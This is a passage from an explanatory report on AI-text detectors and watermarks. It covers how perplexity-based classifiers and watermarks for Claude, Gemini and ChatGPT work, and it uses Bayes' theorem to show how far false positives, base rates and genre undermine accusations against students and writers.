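# Public AI-content detectors: false positives, evasion and forged marks

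## How AI-content detectors work and how their errors are measured

A detection service is a tool that takes content, such as an essay, a photograph or a voice recording, and reports whether AI made it. Teachers use these services to check coursework, and newsrooms use them to check pictures and clips from strangers. Demand grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Schools already had plagiarism checkers, but as Hao (2026) points out in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, those search a database for matching passages, and a chatbot's essay is usually newly composed, with nothing to match.

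AI-content detectors work in two ways. Style-based detectors judge content by its statistical features, without help from the company whose model made it. Others look for a mark that the AI company deliberately added, either a watermark or signed metadata. A watermark is an imperceptible statistical pattern added during generation that can be detected with a secret key. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed note attached to a file that records how the file was made. European law has recently made marks much more common. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark what their generative systems produce since 2 August 2026, and that about 190 organisations had signed the accompanying code of practice by that date.

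### Judging by style

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the software computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Perplexity uses the same machinery to measure how predictable a finished text is. The detector runs the text through a language model, records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and combines them:

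perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

Here T is the number of tokens. If four successive words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, each word is as hard to predict as a random pick from four equally likely words.

Chatbots mostly choose probable words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, meaning that a language model can predict it easily. People choose words less consistently, so a model gives their choices lower probabilities. Turnitin, whose software universities use to screen coursework, bases its detector on this difference. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence, since a person may follow a predictable sentence with an unusual one.

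Perplexity depends on the model used to measure it. Hao wanted to compare essays from several OpenAI models, including GPT-5, but most of those models do not expose the probabilities the calculation needs. Hao therefore measured every essay with GPT-2, a model from 2019. The scores measure how predictable each essay is to GPT-2, which is a useful signal but does not directly show who wrote the essay.

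To turn a perplexity score into a verdict, developers usually train a classifier, a program that learns to separate texts labelled "human" from texts labelled "AI". Some classifiers use features that people chose beforehand. Hao, for example, used each essay's overall perplexity and how much perplexity varied across its sentences. Other classifiers are language models trained further on the raw labelled texts, without preselected features. In Hao's comparison, the raw-text approach was slightly more accurate when the training essays resembled the ones under test. However, it is hard to see why such a classifier flagged a given essay, and its accuracy can fall sharply on a new topic or on text from a model not represented in its training data. Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay works badly, with many false positives and false negatives.

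### Planting a watermark and testing for it

A watermark detector tests for one pattern, regardless of style. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the version that is easiest to follow, the "green list". Before the model draws each word, the software seeds a random number generator with the preceding word and a secret key, then uses it to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software raises the scores of the green words by a fixed amount, and the model draws the next word as usual.

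The nudge matters only where the model could plausibly choose among several words. After "Barack", the word "Obama" is so likely that the model picks it whether it is red or green. Where ten words would fit equally well, the model picks green ones more often than it would without the nudge, and the text still reads as ordinary prose.

Anyone who holds the key can rebuild the lists later, without access to the model. The detector goes through the text, works out for each word which list it fell on, and counts the greens. Suppose the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary and the text is 200 words long (treating each word as one token). A writer who knows nothing of the key will land on green words about a quarter of the time, so 50 by chance. The count will vary from text to text, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.1. If the detector finds 80 green words, the z-score,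 the distance from the expected count in standard deviations, is

z = (80 − 50) / 6.1 = 4.9

Under the usual bell-curve approximation, chance would produce a count this high about once in two million texts. This makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the exact binomial probability is about one in 450,000. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, a later study discussed below, uses the exact calculation in place of the z-score. With either method, the evidence gets stronger quickly as texts get longer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a passage of only 36 tokens in which 28 were green, when 9 were expected by chance. The probability of that happening by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion.

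### The watermark in Claude's text

The green list shifts the odds of words, so the model writes from a slightly different distribution than it otherwise would. A second design, which Anthropic chose for its Claude models, leaves the odds alone and changes only the source of the randomness used to pick each word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to a board game in which the players take successive digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves are as random as before for everyone at the table, but a person who knows pi can recognise the sequence in the record afterwards.

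Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind has used in its own Gemini models and published in *Nature* as *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). The software hashes the key together with the last four tokens to get a seed, which it uses to give every word in the vocabulary a set of scores, each 0 or 1. It then draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score for that round advances, and ties are broken at random. The winner of the final round goes into the text.

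An example with one round shows why this leaves the odds unchanged. Say the model rates "grey" and "overcast" as equally likely, and the software draws two candidates. Half the time it draws the same word twice and uses that word. Otherwise it chooses by score. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0 after a particular four tokens, the software picks "grey" three times in four. After a different four tokens the scores may be reversed, which favours "overcast". Across all contexts, the two words remain equally likely. But the chosen word has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for words written without the key.

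To test a text, the detector recomputes the scores and averages them. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds per word, so a 200-word text has 6,000 scores. If those scores behave like fair coin flips, unmarked text should average one half with a standard deviation of about 0.006, so even a small excess is detectable.

The signal is weaker where the model has little choice of next word. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Code is the hardest common kind of text to detect. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models and found that detection on code stayed near chance.

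Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026 for every Claude model released after 2 August. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists text watermarks on older models, back to Claude Opus 3. The mark may be unreliable on six of these older models if a developer changes the sampling settings, which control how freely the model picks words other than the most likely ones.

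Anthropic has not disclosed how many preceding words feed the seed in its version of the published method, how it manages its keys, or when it switches the mark off for repeated phrases. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find the watermark without the key. The experiments repeatedly had Claude write a sentence containing a string of digits and then choose one of four words, to see whether changing the digits shifted its choices. Ten initial set-ups found nothing on a model that Anthropic says carries the mark. A redesigned test found a shift on Claude Fable and none on two models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. The result was still inconclusive by the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some digit strings more than others. When Anthropic later marked the two comparison models, a shift of the same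 size appeared in one of them, with no refusals, which makes a real watermark the most likely explanation.

OpenAI introduced its own text watermark, textGrain, for ChatGPT users in the EU in *Advancing content provenance* on 5 October 2026. OpenAI describes several adjusted sets of word probabilities that average out to the model's original ones. At each step, a key selects one of these sets, and the model draws the next word from it.

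Companies add signed metadata to files, commonly using the C2PA standard, which camera makers and news organisations also use. A checker verifies the signature and reads the metadata, without using statistics. Taking a screenshot or converting the file removes the metadata, so OpenAI also puts an invisible SynthID watermark in its images.

### Counting the errors

Every statistical detector gives each item a score and flags it as AI-made if the score is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI-made items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

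Turnitin openly accepts that its detector will miss some AI text in order to limit false positives. Its model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 and labels the sentence AI if the score passes a threshold. The teacher sees the percentage of sentences labelled AI, but Turnitin withholds this figure when it falls between 1% and 19% because false positives are a risk there. The company aims to flag fewer than one in 100 fully human documents. As a result, a paper it scores at 50% might really be 65% AI.

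OpenAI has published similar figures for textGrain, based on text generated from 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of texts detected ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. OpenAI later strengthened the mark in the languages where detection was weaker. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used the green list to detect 98.4% of 200-token passages at a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. But they used a small research model and a watermark that was free to change word probabilities, so their result is a poor guide to how well a commercial chatbot's watermark will work.

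A detector's detection rate and false positive rate both depend on its threshold. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes the plot in one number, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. AUROC equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one.

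When a detector is used to accuse writers, its detection rate at a very low false positive rate is more useful than its AUROC, because detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely at that rate. Suppose one detector scores 90% of AI texts above every human text and the remaining 10% below every human text. Its AUROC is 0.9, and it can catch 90% of AI texts without flagging any human text. A second detector scores 10% of human texts above every AI text and the other 90% below every AI text. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but at any threshold that keeps the false positive rate under 10%, it catches no AI texts.

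### Where a false positive rate comes from

A watermark's false positive rate can be calculated. In the green-list test, the null distribution (the spread of scores expected from text without the watermark) follows from how the key divides the vocabulary. The key splits the words without regard to who is writing, so about a quarter of the words should be green whether the writer is a poet, a lawyer or a student writing in a second language. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could therefore calculate in advance that a threshold of z = 4 gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. In the 200-word example, that threshold flags texts with 75 or more green words.

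The calculation assumes that each word's colour is a fresh random draw, but the same word after the same predecessor always gets the same colour. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name fifty times gets fifty green words from a single random draw. Kirchenbauer and colleagues correct for this by counting each repeated pair only once. The calculation still assumes that the lists for different preceding words are independent. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) tests assumptions of this kind for seven text watermarks and three image watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, no company had published the calibration of the text detector it actually runs, so outsiders could not check the real rate against the theory.

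Developers can't calculate a style-based detector's false positive rate this way, because nobody has a formula for how people write. They can only run the detector on a sample of human work and count the mistakes. Hao tested each detector on 100 human essays, so a single wrong flag changes the measured rate by one percentage point. Even zero wrong flags would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Confirming a rate as low as 3 in 100,000 by testing would take hundreds of thousands of human texts.

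Before each update, Turnitin runs its detector on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT's release, which almost certainly had human authors. The sampling error in the false positive rate is only about a hundredth of a percentage point. However, old academic papers may not be representative of the work now being tested, such as a first-year student's reflective essay or a job application. The average can also hide a much higher false positive rate for some kinds of writers.

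### The main services in December 2026

The best-known detectors for text are style-based. Hao lists GPTZero, Originality.AI, Grammarly and Turnitin among the public tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe Pangram, also widely used, as working from patterns in wording. The AI companies' own checkers look only for marks. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It also covers content from partner companies, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. OpenAI has a public page for checking files, and Anthropic has a free checker.

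| Service | What it accepts | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | Prose of at least 300 words | Word-probability patterns, sentence by sentence |
| GPTZero | Text | Style; its first version, in 2023, measured perplexity and burstiness |
| Pangram | Text | Patterns such as word choice, through a trained classifier |
| Originality.AI, Grammarly | Text | Style |
| Google's SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | SynthID watermarks from Google and partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA |
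| OpenAI's verification page | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI's signed metadata and SynthID watermarks |
| OpenAI's text detector | Text | The textGrain watermark |
| Claude Content Checker | Files | Anthropic's signed metadata |
| Claude watermark detection | Text | Claude's text watermark |

OpenAI and Anthropic let only organisations they approve use their text detectors. Members of the public can check a picture for a mark, but they cannot check a paragraph for Claude's or ChatGPT's watermark and have to rely on a style-based detector.

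## What a positive result proves about one text

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI. A teacher with a flagged essay wants to know the probability that AI wrote it. Calculating that from the false positive rate also requires the base rate, which is the share of AI-written texts among all the texts checked.

### How often a flag is right

Flags come from AI-made texts that the detector catches and from human texts that it flags by mistake. As a share of all texts, the correct flags amount to base rate × detection rate, and the mistaken ones to (1 − base rate) × false positive rate. The probability that a flagged text is AI-made is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

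P(AI-made | flagged) = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flagged text is AI-made. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) quotes a survey in which 12% of UK undergraduates had put AI-generated text straight into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. Suppose that, at that rate, 1,200 of 10,000 essays are AI-made, and the detector catches 80% of them, or 960. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 8,800 human essays, or 88, then 960 of its 1,048 flags are correct, about 92%.

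The survey's 12% is a share of students, though. A student who once pasted in a chatbot's paragraph may have written everything else unaided, so the share of AI-made essays could be much lower. The table repeats the calculation for a base rate of 2% and for a detector with a higher false positive rate.

| Base rate | False positive rate | AI-made essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are correct |
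|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1% | 960 | 88 | 92% |
| 12% | 5% | 960 | 440 | 69% |
| 2% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 2% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |

With a 1% false positive rate, 92% of the same detector's flags are correct in one group of students and 62% in the other. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives a starker example, a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. About 16% of its flags are correct if one essay in 100 is AI-made, compared with 95% if half are.

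The detection rate matters less than the false positive rate. In the table's first row, catching every AI essay would raise the share of positive results that are correct from 92% to 93%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 96%.

Teachers rarely know what share of their essays are AI-written, but they can use the share that a detector flags to estimate how many of its flags could be wrong. A detector with a 1% false positive rate will, on average, wrongly flag at most 1% of all the essays. If it flags 2% of them, up to half of its flags could be mistakes. If it flags 30%, at most about one in 30 could be.

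That limit can favour the detector. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. At its strictest setting, it flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of essays in each of the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT, and 29.4% in 2025. Unless GPTZero's error rate on human essays has risen since, no more than about 1% of the 2025 flags were false. Most applicants in 2025 had at least one flagged essay, although the programme prohibited AI writing.

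OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced a much weaker detector, a free public tool, on 31 January. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. OpenAI withdrew it by 20 July that year, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-made by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. For a detector with rates of 80% and 1%, the multiplier is 80. OpenAI's classifier had rates of 26% and 9%, so its multiplier was about 2.9. If 12% of essays were AI-made, a flag from the classifier would have raised the probability for an essay to only 28%, so about seven in ten flagged essays would have been human-written. OpenAI had already set the threshold so that the tool flagged a text only when its confidence was very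 high.

### Forty essays in a degree

If a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each essay and its errors are independent, an honest student who writes 40 essays for a degree has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of never being flagged. About one in three such students would be falsely flagged at least once.

Errors added up this way in the admissions data, where each applicant submitted five essays. In 2020, when GPTZero's flags were almost certainly all false, its loosest setting flagged 1.4% of essays and 6.4% of applicants. If the errors had been independent, it would have flagged 6.8% of applicants. Pangram, the other detector that Isley and colleagues tried, flagged 2.8% of essays and 11.9% of applicants at its loosest setting in 2022, compared with the 13.2% of applicants expected if errors were independent. Gaps of this size would appear if a few applicants received more than one false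 flag each.

One person's essays can be expected to get somewhat similar results, because a style-based detector responds to wording and people tend to keep their wording habits from one essay to the next. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested the effect of wording using professional editing, which changes a manuscript's wording but not its author or content. The same edits raised scores on some of their 13 detectors and lowered them on others.

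Suppose a detector falsely flags 1% of human-written essays on average, but nine in ten students write in a way that never triggers it, and the remaining tenth have a 10% chance of a false flag on every essay. Over 40 essays, only about 10% of students ever get a false flag, compared with 33% if every student had the same 1% chance on each essay. But nearly everyone in the higher-risk tenth gets at least one, and they average four each.

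A flag is also much weaker evidence against those students. With a personal false positive rate of 10% and a base rate of 12%, a flag is right only 52% of the time. Each flag multiplies the odds of AI use by 8 for a student in this unlucky tenth, compared with 80 if the 1% rate applied to everyone and errors were independent. A teacher is likely to treat a second flag on the same student as confirmation, but an honest student in this group should expect several flags over three years.

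The detectors' errors clustered mildly by writer in the admissions essays. Those were short pieces by applicants to one programme, and the detectors' error rates were low, so the clustering may be stronger or weaker elsewhere.

### Setting the threshold

Where to put a detector's threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, writes this as a rule. Let c_FP be the cost of punishing someone who did nothing wrong and c_FN the cost of letting an offender pass. Acting on a flag is worthwhile only if

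P(offender | flagged) > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed offender, acting on a flag is justified only when the probability that it is correct exceeds 67%. If a false accusation is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91%, which only the first row of the table exceeds, and barely. At a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 99%, and no row reaches it. The harm also depends on the action taken. Asking a student to talk through an essay does far less harm than failing them, so a flag can be enough to justify a conversation but not a penalty.

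Turnitin builds one such judgement into its software by withholding scores under 20%. If it wrongly labels five sentences of a 50-sentence essay as AI-written, the score is 10%. Since July 2024, according to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report*, the teacher in that case sees an asterisk, with no number or highlighted passages. The teacher sees the same asterisk if the student pasted in five sentences from a chatbot.

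Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of less than 1% applied only to documents with AI scores above 20%, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). An essay written without AI that scored 10% did not count as a false positive.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions themselves set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate they will tolerate, before they pick a detector. An institution with a cap of 0.5%, for example, runs each candidate detector on a sample of human writing and adjusts the detector's threshold until it flags no more than 0.5% of the sample. It then compares how much AI text each detector misses at that setting. The cap makes detectors comparable even though a score of 0.7 from one company may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

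Their trial used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from four AI models current in mid-2025. With false positives capped at 1%, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of the AI passages, depending on the model. With the cap at 0.5%, it missed all of them, because it wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. At that cap, Originality.AI missed between 0.8% and 23%, and Pangram missed less than 0.5%. The detectors and models have changed since, so the method is more useful now than the ranking.

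A cap on false positives is also only as reliable as the sample used to test it. Jabarian and Imas included a cap of 0.01%, or one false accusation in 10,000, but a single error among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%. A threshold that meets the cap on news articles and novels may not meet it on essays by first-year students.

### Asking several detectors

A teacher who doubts one detector may try another, but whether that helps depends on how they combine the results. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of AI texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones, with independent errors. If the teacher acts when either one flags the essay, they catch 96% of AI texts, but the false positive rate doubles to about 2%. If they act only when both flag it, the false positive rate falls to 0.01% and the detection rate to 64%. A teacher who tries one free website after another until one flags the essay is following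 the "either" rule, perhaps without noticing.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested that rule with 23 detectors, each trained on abstracts rewritten by a different AI model and set to flag 1% of human abstracts. Acting on a flag from any one of them caught at least 98% of the rewrites from every model, but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. Independent errors would have given 21%, so the false flags partly overlapped. A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the rewrites from the newest model. Setting one threshold for the 23 detectors as a group reduced false flags to about the single detector's level, and the group missed one in six of the newest model's rewrites.

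Requiring agreement works well when the detectors err on different texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both flagged the same 5,278 pages, or 0.3%, compared with the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Two detectors with independent error rates of about 5.5% each would produce that much overlap, so requiring agreement can turn two mediocre false positive rates into a low one. The two detectors tended to flag the same AI-made texts, so requiring agreement misses a smaller share of them than the 64% in the example suggests.

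Requiring detectors to agree also reduces false positives for images. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), acting on a positive result from any one of three detectors gave a false positive rate of 20.7% over 4,000 images. Requiring two to agree reduced the rate to 1.7%, and requiring all three reduced it to zero. However, on a smaller set, requiring the two least similar detectors to agree produced no false positives but caught only 15 of 200 AI images.

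Agreement among several detectors is weaker evidence if they share a weakness. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors of the time on 91 essays by people writing in a second language. All seven flagged 18 of the essays. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average, so if their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three at most. Several of the early detectors relied on perplexity, so they could all flag a writer's plain, predictable prose for the same reason.

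### What "98% AI" means

When a detector reports a percentage, it is usually the share of the text that was flagged, not the probability that the writer cheated. Turnitin reports a share of sentences, and Pangram reports a share of larger pieces. NeurIPS (2026), a large AI conference that screened submissions with Pangram, explained that the software cuts a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, flags each window to which it gives more than a 0.75 probability of containing AI text, and reports the percentage of windows flagged. A paper can therefore score 100% without being entirely AI-written.

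Window size changes the score considerably. When the NeurIPS chairs cut the windows to about 100 words, the share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Ten test papers written entirely by ChatGPT averaged 100% with the default windows and 62% with windows of about 50 words. Turnitin's percentages are inexact too. Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University tested it on 81 essays with known amounts of AI text. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays. It often overestimated the AI share in essays that were 15% to 40% AI, and consistently underestimated it in those that were 70% to 100% AI.

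Some detectors report a model's estimate of the probability that a text is AI-made. Schnell points out that even a well-calibrated estimate has a base rate built into it. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on equal numbers of human and AI essays, so that among essays scoring 98%, AI essays outnumber human ones 49 to 1. In a class where 2% of essays are AI-made, the same score means a probability of 50%, and where 12% are, it means 87%. Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar writing. OpenAI warned that its classifier was sometimes "extremely confident in a wrong prediction" on text very different from its training data.

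Even a correct positive result doesn't prove misconduct, which depends on what the writer did and what the rules allowed. Hullman imagines a conference where 40% of authors write for themselves, 40% let AI do much of the thinking and the writing, and 20% work out their own ideas and have AI put them into words. A near-perfect detector would flag the last two groups. If the conference objects only to papers that AI did the thinking for, a third of the flagged authors did nothing it objects to, even though the detector was right about their text.

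Detectors can also flag human writing that AI has only corrected, though the evidence conflicts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had AI lightly edit research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. The detectors flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero 38%. The NeurIPS chairs had AI proofread and lightly copy-edit ten human-written passages, and Pangram flagged none. Ten passages are too few to rule out a sizeable error rate, and the two tests used different editing instructions and thresholds. Where a course allows AI proofreading, a detector could correctly flag AI wording in a student's work even though the student broke no rule.

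## Which human writing gets flagged

Detectors wrongly flag some people's writing more often than others'. The best-known evidence, from 2023, concerns people writing in a second language. Tests of newer commercial detectors have found far fewer false positives, though a few kinds of writing are still prone to them.

### Second-language essays in 2023

The experiment described above comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, which they had collected from a Chinese education forum. In the published figures, which Schnell quotes, the average false positive rate was 61.3% on these essays and about 5% on 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14 years old. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by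 at least one detector.

The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had clearly lower perplexity than the rest. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and familiar sentence patterns, which makes their prose predictable, like a chatbot's. Even fairly small differences in vocabulary can noticeably change perplexity. If a writer replaces one word in ten with a word to which the model assigns a tenth of the probability, and the probabilities of the other words stay the same, the text's perplexity rises by 26% (10^0.1 ≈ 1.26).

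Liang and colleagues then tested the effect of wording by having ChatGPT revise the essays. When it made the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%. When it simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from about 5% to 57%. These results are better evidence about wording than the comparison between the two groups, who differed in age and task as well as language. But ChatGPT did the rewording, so the flags on the simplified American essays were not entirely false, and most of the revised TOEFL essays passed as human even though AI had changed them.

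The same pattern appeared, but more weakly, among professional researchers. Liang and colleagues measured the perplexity of 1,574 abstracts accepted by a large machine-learning conference whose deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Authors based in countries where English is not the native language wrote more predictable abstracts, even among papers with similar review scores, though the difference barely reached statistical significance.

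These results are for seven detectors from early 2023, most of which were based on GPT-2. The sample was also small and came from one forum.

### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Comparing two groups of writers leaves it unclear whether a gap comes from their language or from their subjects, education and purposes. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by using the edited manuscripts mentioned above, since two versions of the same text differ only in wording. Wordvice, an English editing company that employs one of the three researchers, supplied 135,389 manuscripts that non-native speakers had written between 2018 and 2025, each with a version revised by a native-speaking editor. About half were academic papers and more than a third were application essays. Wordvice barred its editors from rewriting with AI but let them use it to catch mechanical errors such as faulty punctuation.

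Park and colleagues ran 13 openly available detectors on 104,752 manuscripts from 2018 to 2022. Almost all of the manuscripts predate ChatGPT, so nearly every flag is a false positive. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four simple detectors, which only measure how predictable the words are, flagged at least 99.8% of the unedited texts. OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text flagged 93%, and another, RADAR, flagged 88%. Three others flagged between 17% and 25%, and the other four flagged less than 1%.

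The extreme rates reflect the thresholds as much as the detectors. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for each tool. For the detector that averages log-probabilities, this rule flags any text with a perplexity below about 148. The manuscripts' average score corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 20, so almost all of them were bound to be flagged.

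A false positive rate near zero does not prove that a detector works. The test included no AI-written texts, so a detector that never flags anything would also have scored 0%. Binoculars, one of the four detectors with low rates, compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same words. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Binoculars, RADAR, OpenAI's 2019 detector and a fourth open tool at thresholds that flagged 1% of human abstracts. Each tool missed more than two-thirds of the AI rewrites from each of 23 models.

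The comparison within pairs is more informative, because the direction in which a score moves does not depend on the threshold. Editing raised the false positive rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32% but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Scores tended to move more in manuscripts that had been edited more heavily. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. The effects were often weak, though. The amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes, and only seven of the 13 detectors shifted by an amount that researchers conventionally treat as large enough to matter.

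Editing for grammar probably makes a text easier to predict by correcting misplaced articles and odd prepositions, whereas the vocabulary enrichment that Liang and colleagues tried makes it harder to predict by adding unusual words. That would explain why scores based on predictability generally rose after editing. MAGE was trained on labelled examples of human and AI text, and may rely on other features.

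Park and colleagues did not test any commercial service. They also had no manuscripts by native speakers, so their results show that detectors respond to wording, but not whether second-language writers get flagged more often than others.

### Commercial detectors, by length and genre

Commercial detectors do much better on old human writing. Jabarian and Imas also broke down the errors on their 1,992 human passages by genre. Their comparison above capped false positives, but here they used the threshold that best separated human from AI text for each detector and genre.

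| Genre | Average length in words | GPTZero | Originality.AI | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| News articles | 460 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

False positive rates are highest in the two shortest genres. A short text gives a detector fewer words to work with, so one or two unusual choices can swing the score. On passages under 50 words, GPTZero's false positive rate reached 3.3% and Pangram's 2.5%, both on restaurant reviews. There were only 160 passages this short, so each mistake moves the rates a lot. Originality.AI did not score some of them because they were too short. An open detector that Jabarian and Imas included as a baseline flagged 31% to 78% of human texts, depending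 on the genre.

Factors other than length also affect which writing gets flagged. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words. The passages came from work that 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.AI flagged 19 (4%), of which 16 were fiction. Those 16 were 10% of the fiction passages, compared with the 0.3% that Jabarian and Imas measured on novels.

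Jabarian and Imas used excerpts from novels on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, while Epoch AI used recent short stories. Originality.AI had also changed versions between the tests. Epoch AI used five passages per author, so a few writers with an unusual style could account for most of the 16 flags. The detector's false-positive rate on modern fiction is still probably well above its average for all genres.

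Other tests on old writing also found few false positives for the two best performers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID, a public benchmark that includes research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news. Neither flagged any, though their developers may have used the same texts in training. Nakajima and Mizuno gave Pangram 5,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one. However, Pangram also labelled up to 80% of one AI model's rewrites as fully human, so it avoids false accusations partly by missing a lot of AI text.

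The definition of a flag can matter more than the choice of detector. In the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, Pangram labelled at most 0.1% of essays as AI-written in each year before applicants could have used ChatGPT. Counting its "mixed" label, for texts it judges part human and part AI, raises the rate for those years to between 1.4% and 2.8%. An applicant whose university treats "mixed" as cheating is therefore at least ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

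Stray text can also trigger a flag. Isley and colleagues removed headings, essay questions and leftover formatting before running the detectors for their main results. This cleaning changed the labels on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to another label. A teacher who pastes in the assignment question with the answer could get a different verdict than one who pastes only the answer.

Most of this evidence comes from English text. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) measured a false positive rate of 8% for Originality.AI on human-written Arabic articles, several times its rate on any English genre in the table above.

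### Companies' claims beside independent results

Detector companies commonly claim false positive rates below 1%. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives 0.004% for its own detector on academic essays, or one in 25,000. It also quotes a Turnitin white paper that puts Turnitin's rate at 0.51% of documents, about one in 200. The independent results for human writing look like this:

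| Detector | Company's claim | Independent results |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.004% of academic essays | 1 of 5,000 abstracts (Nakajima and Mizuno); 0 of 495 passages (Epoch AI); at most 0.1% of application essays, "AI" label only (Isley and colleagues) |
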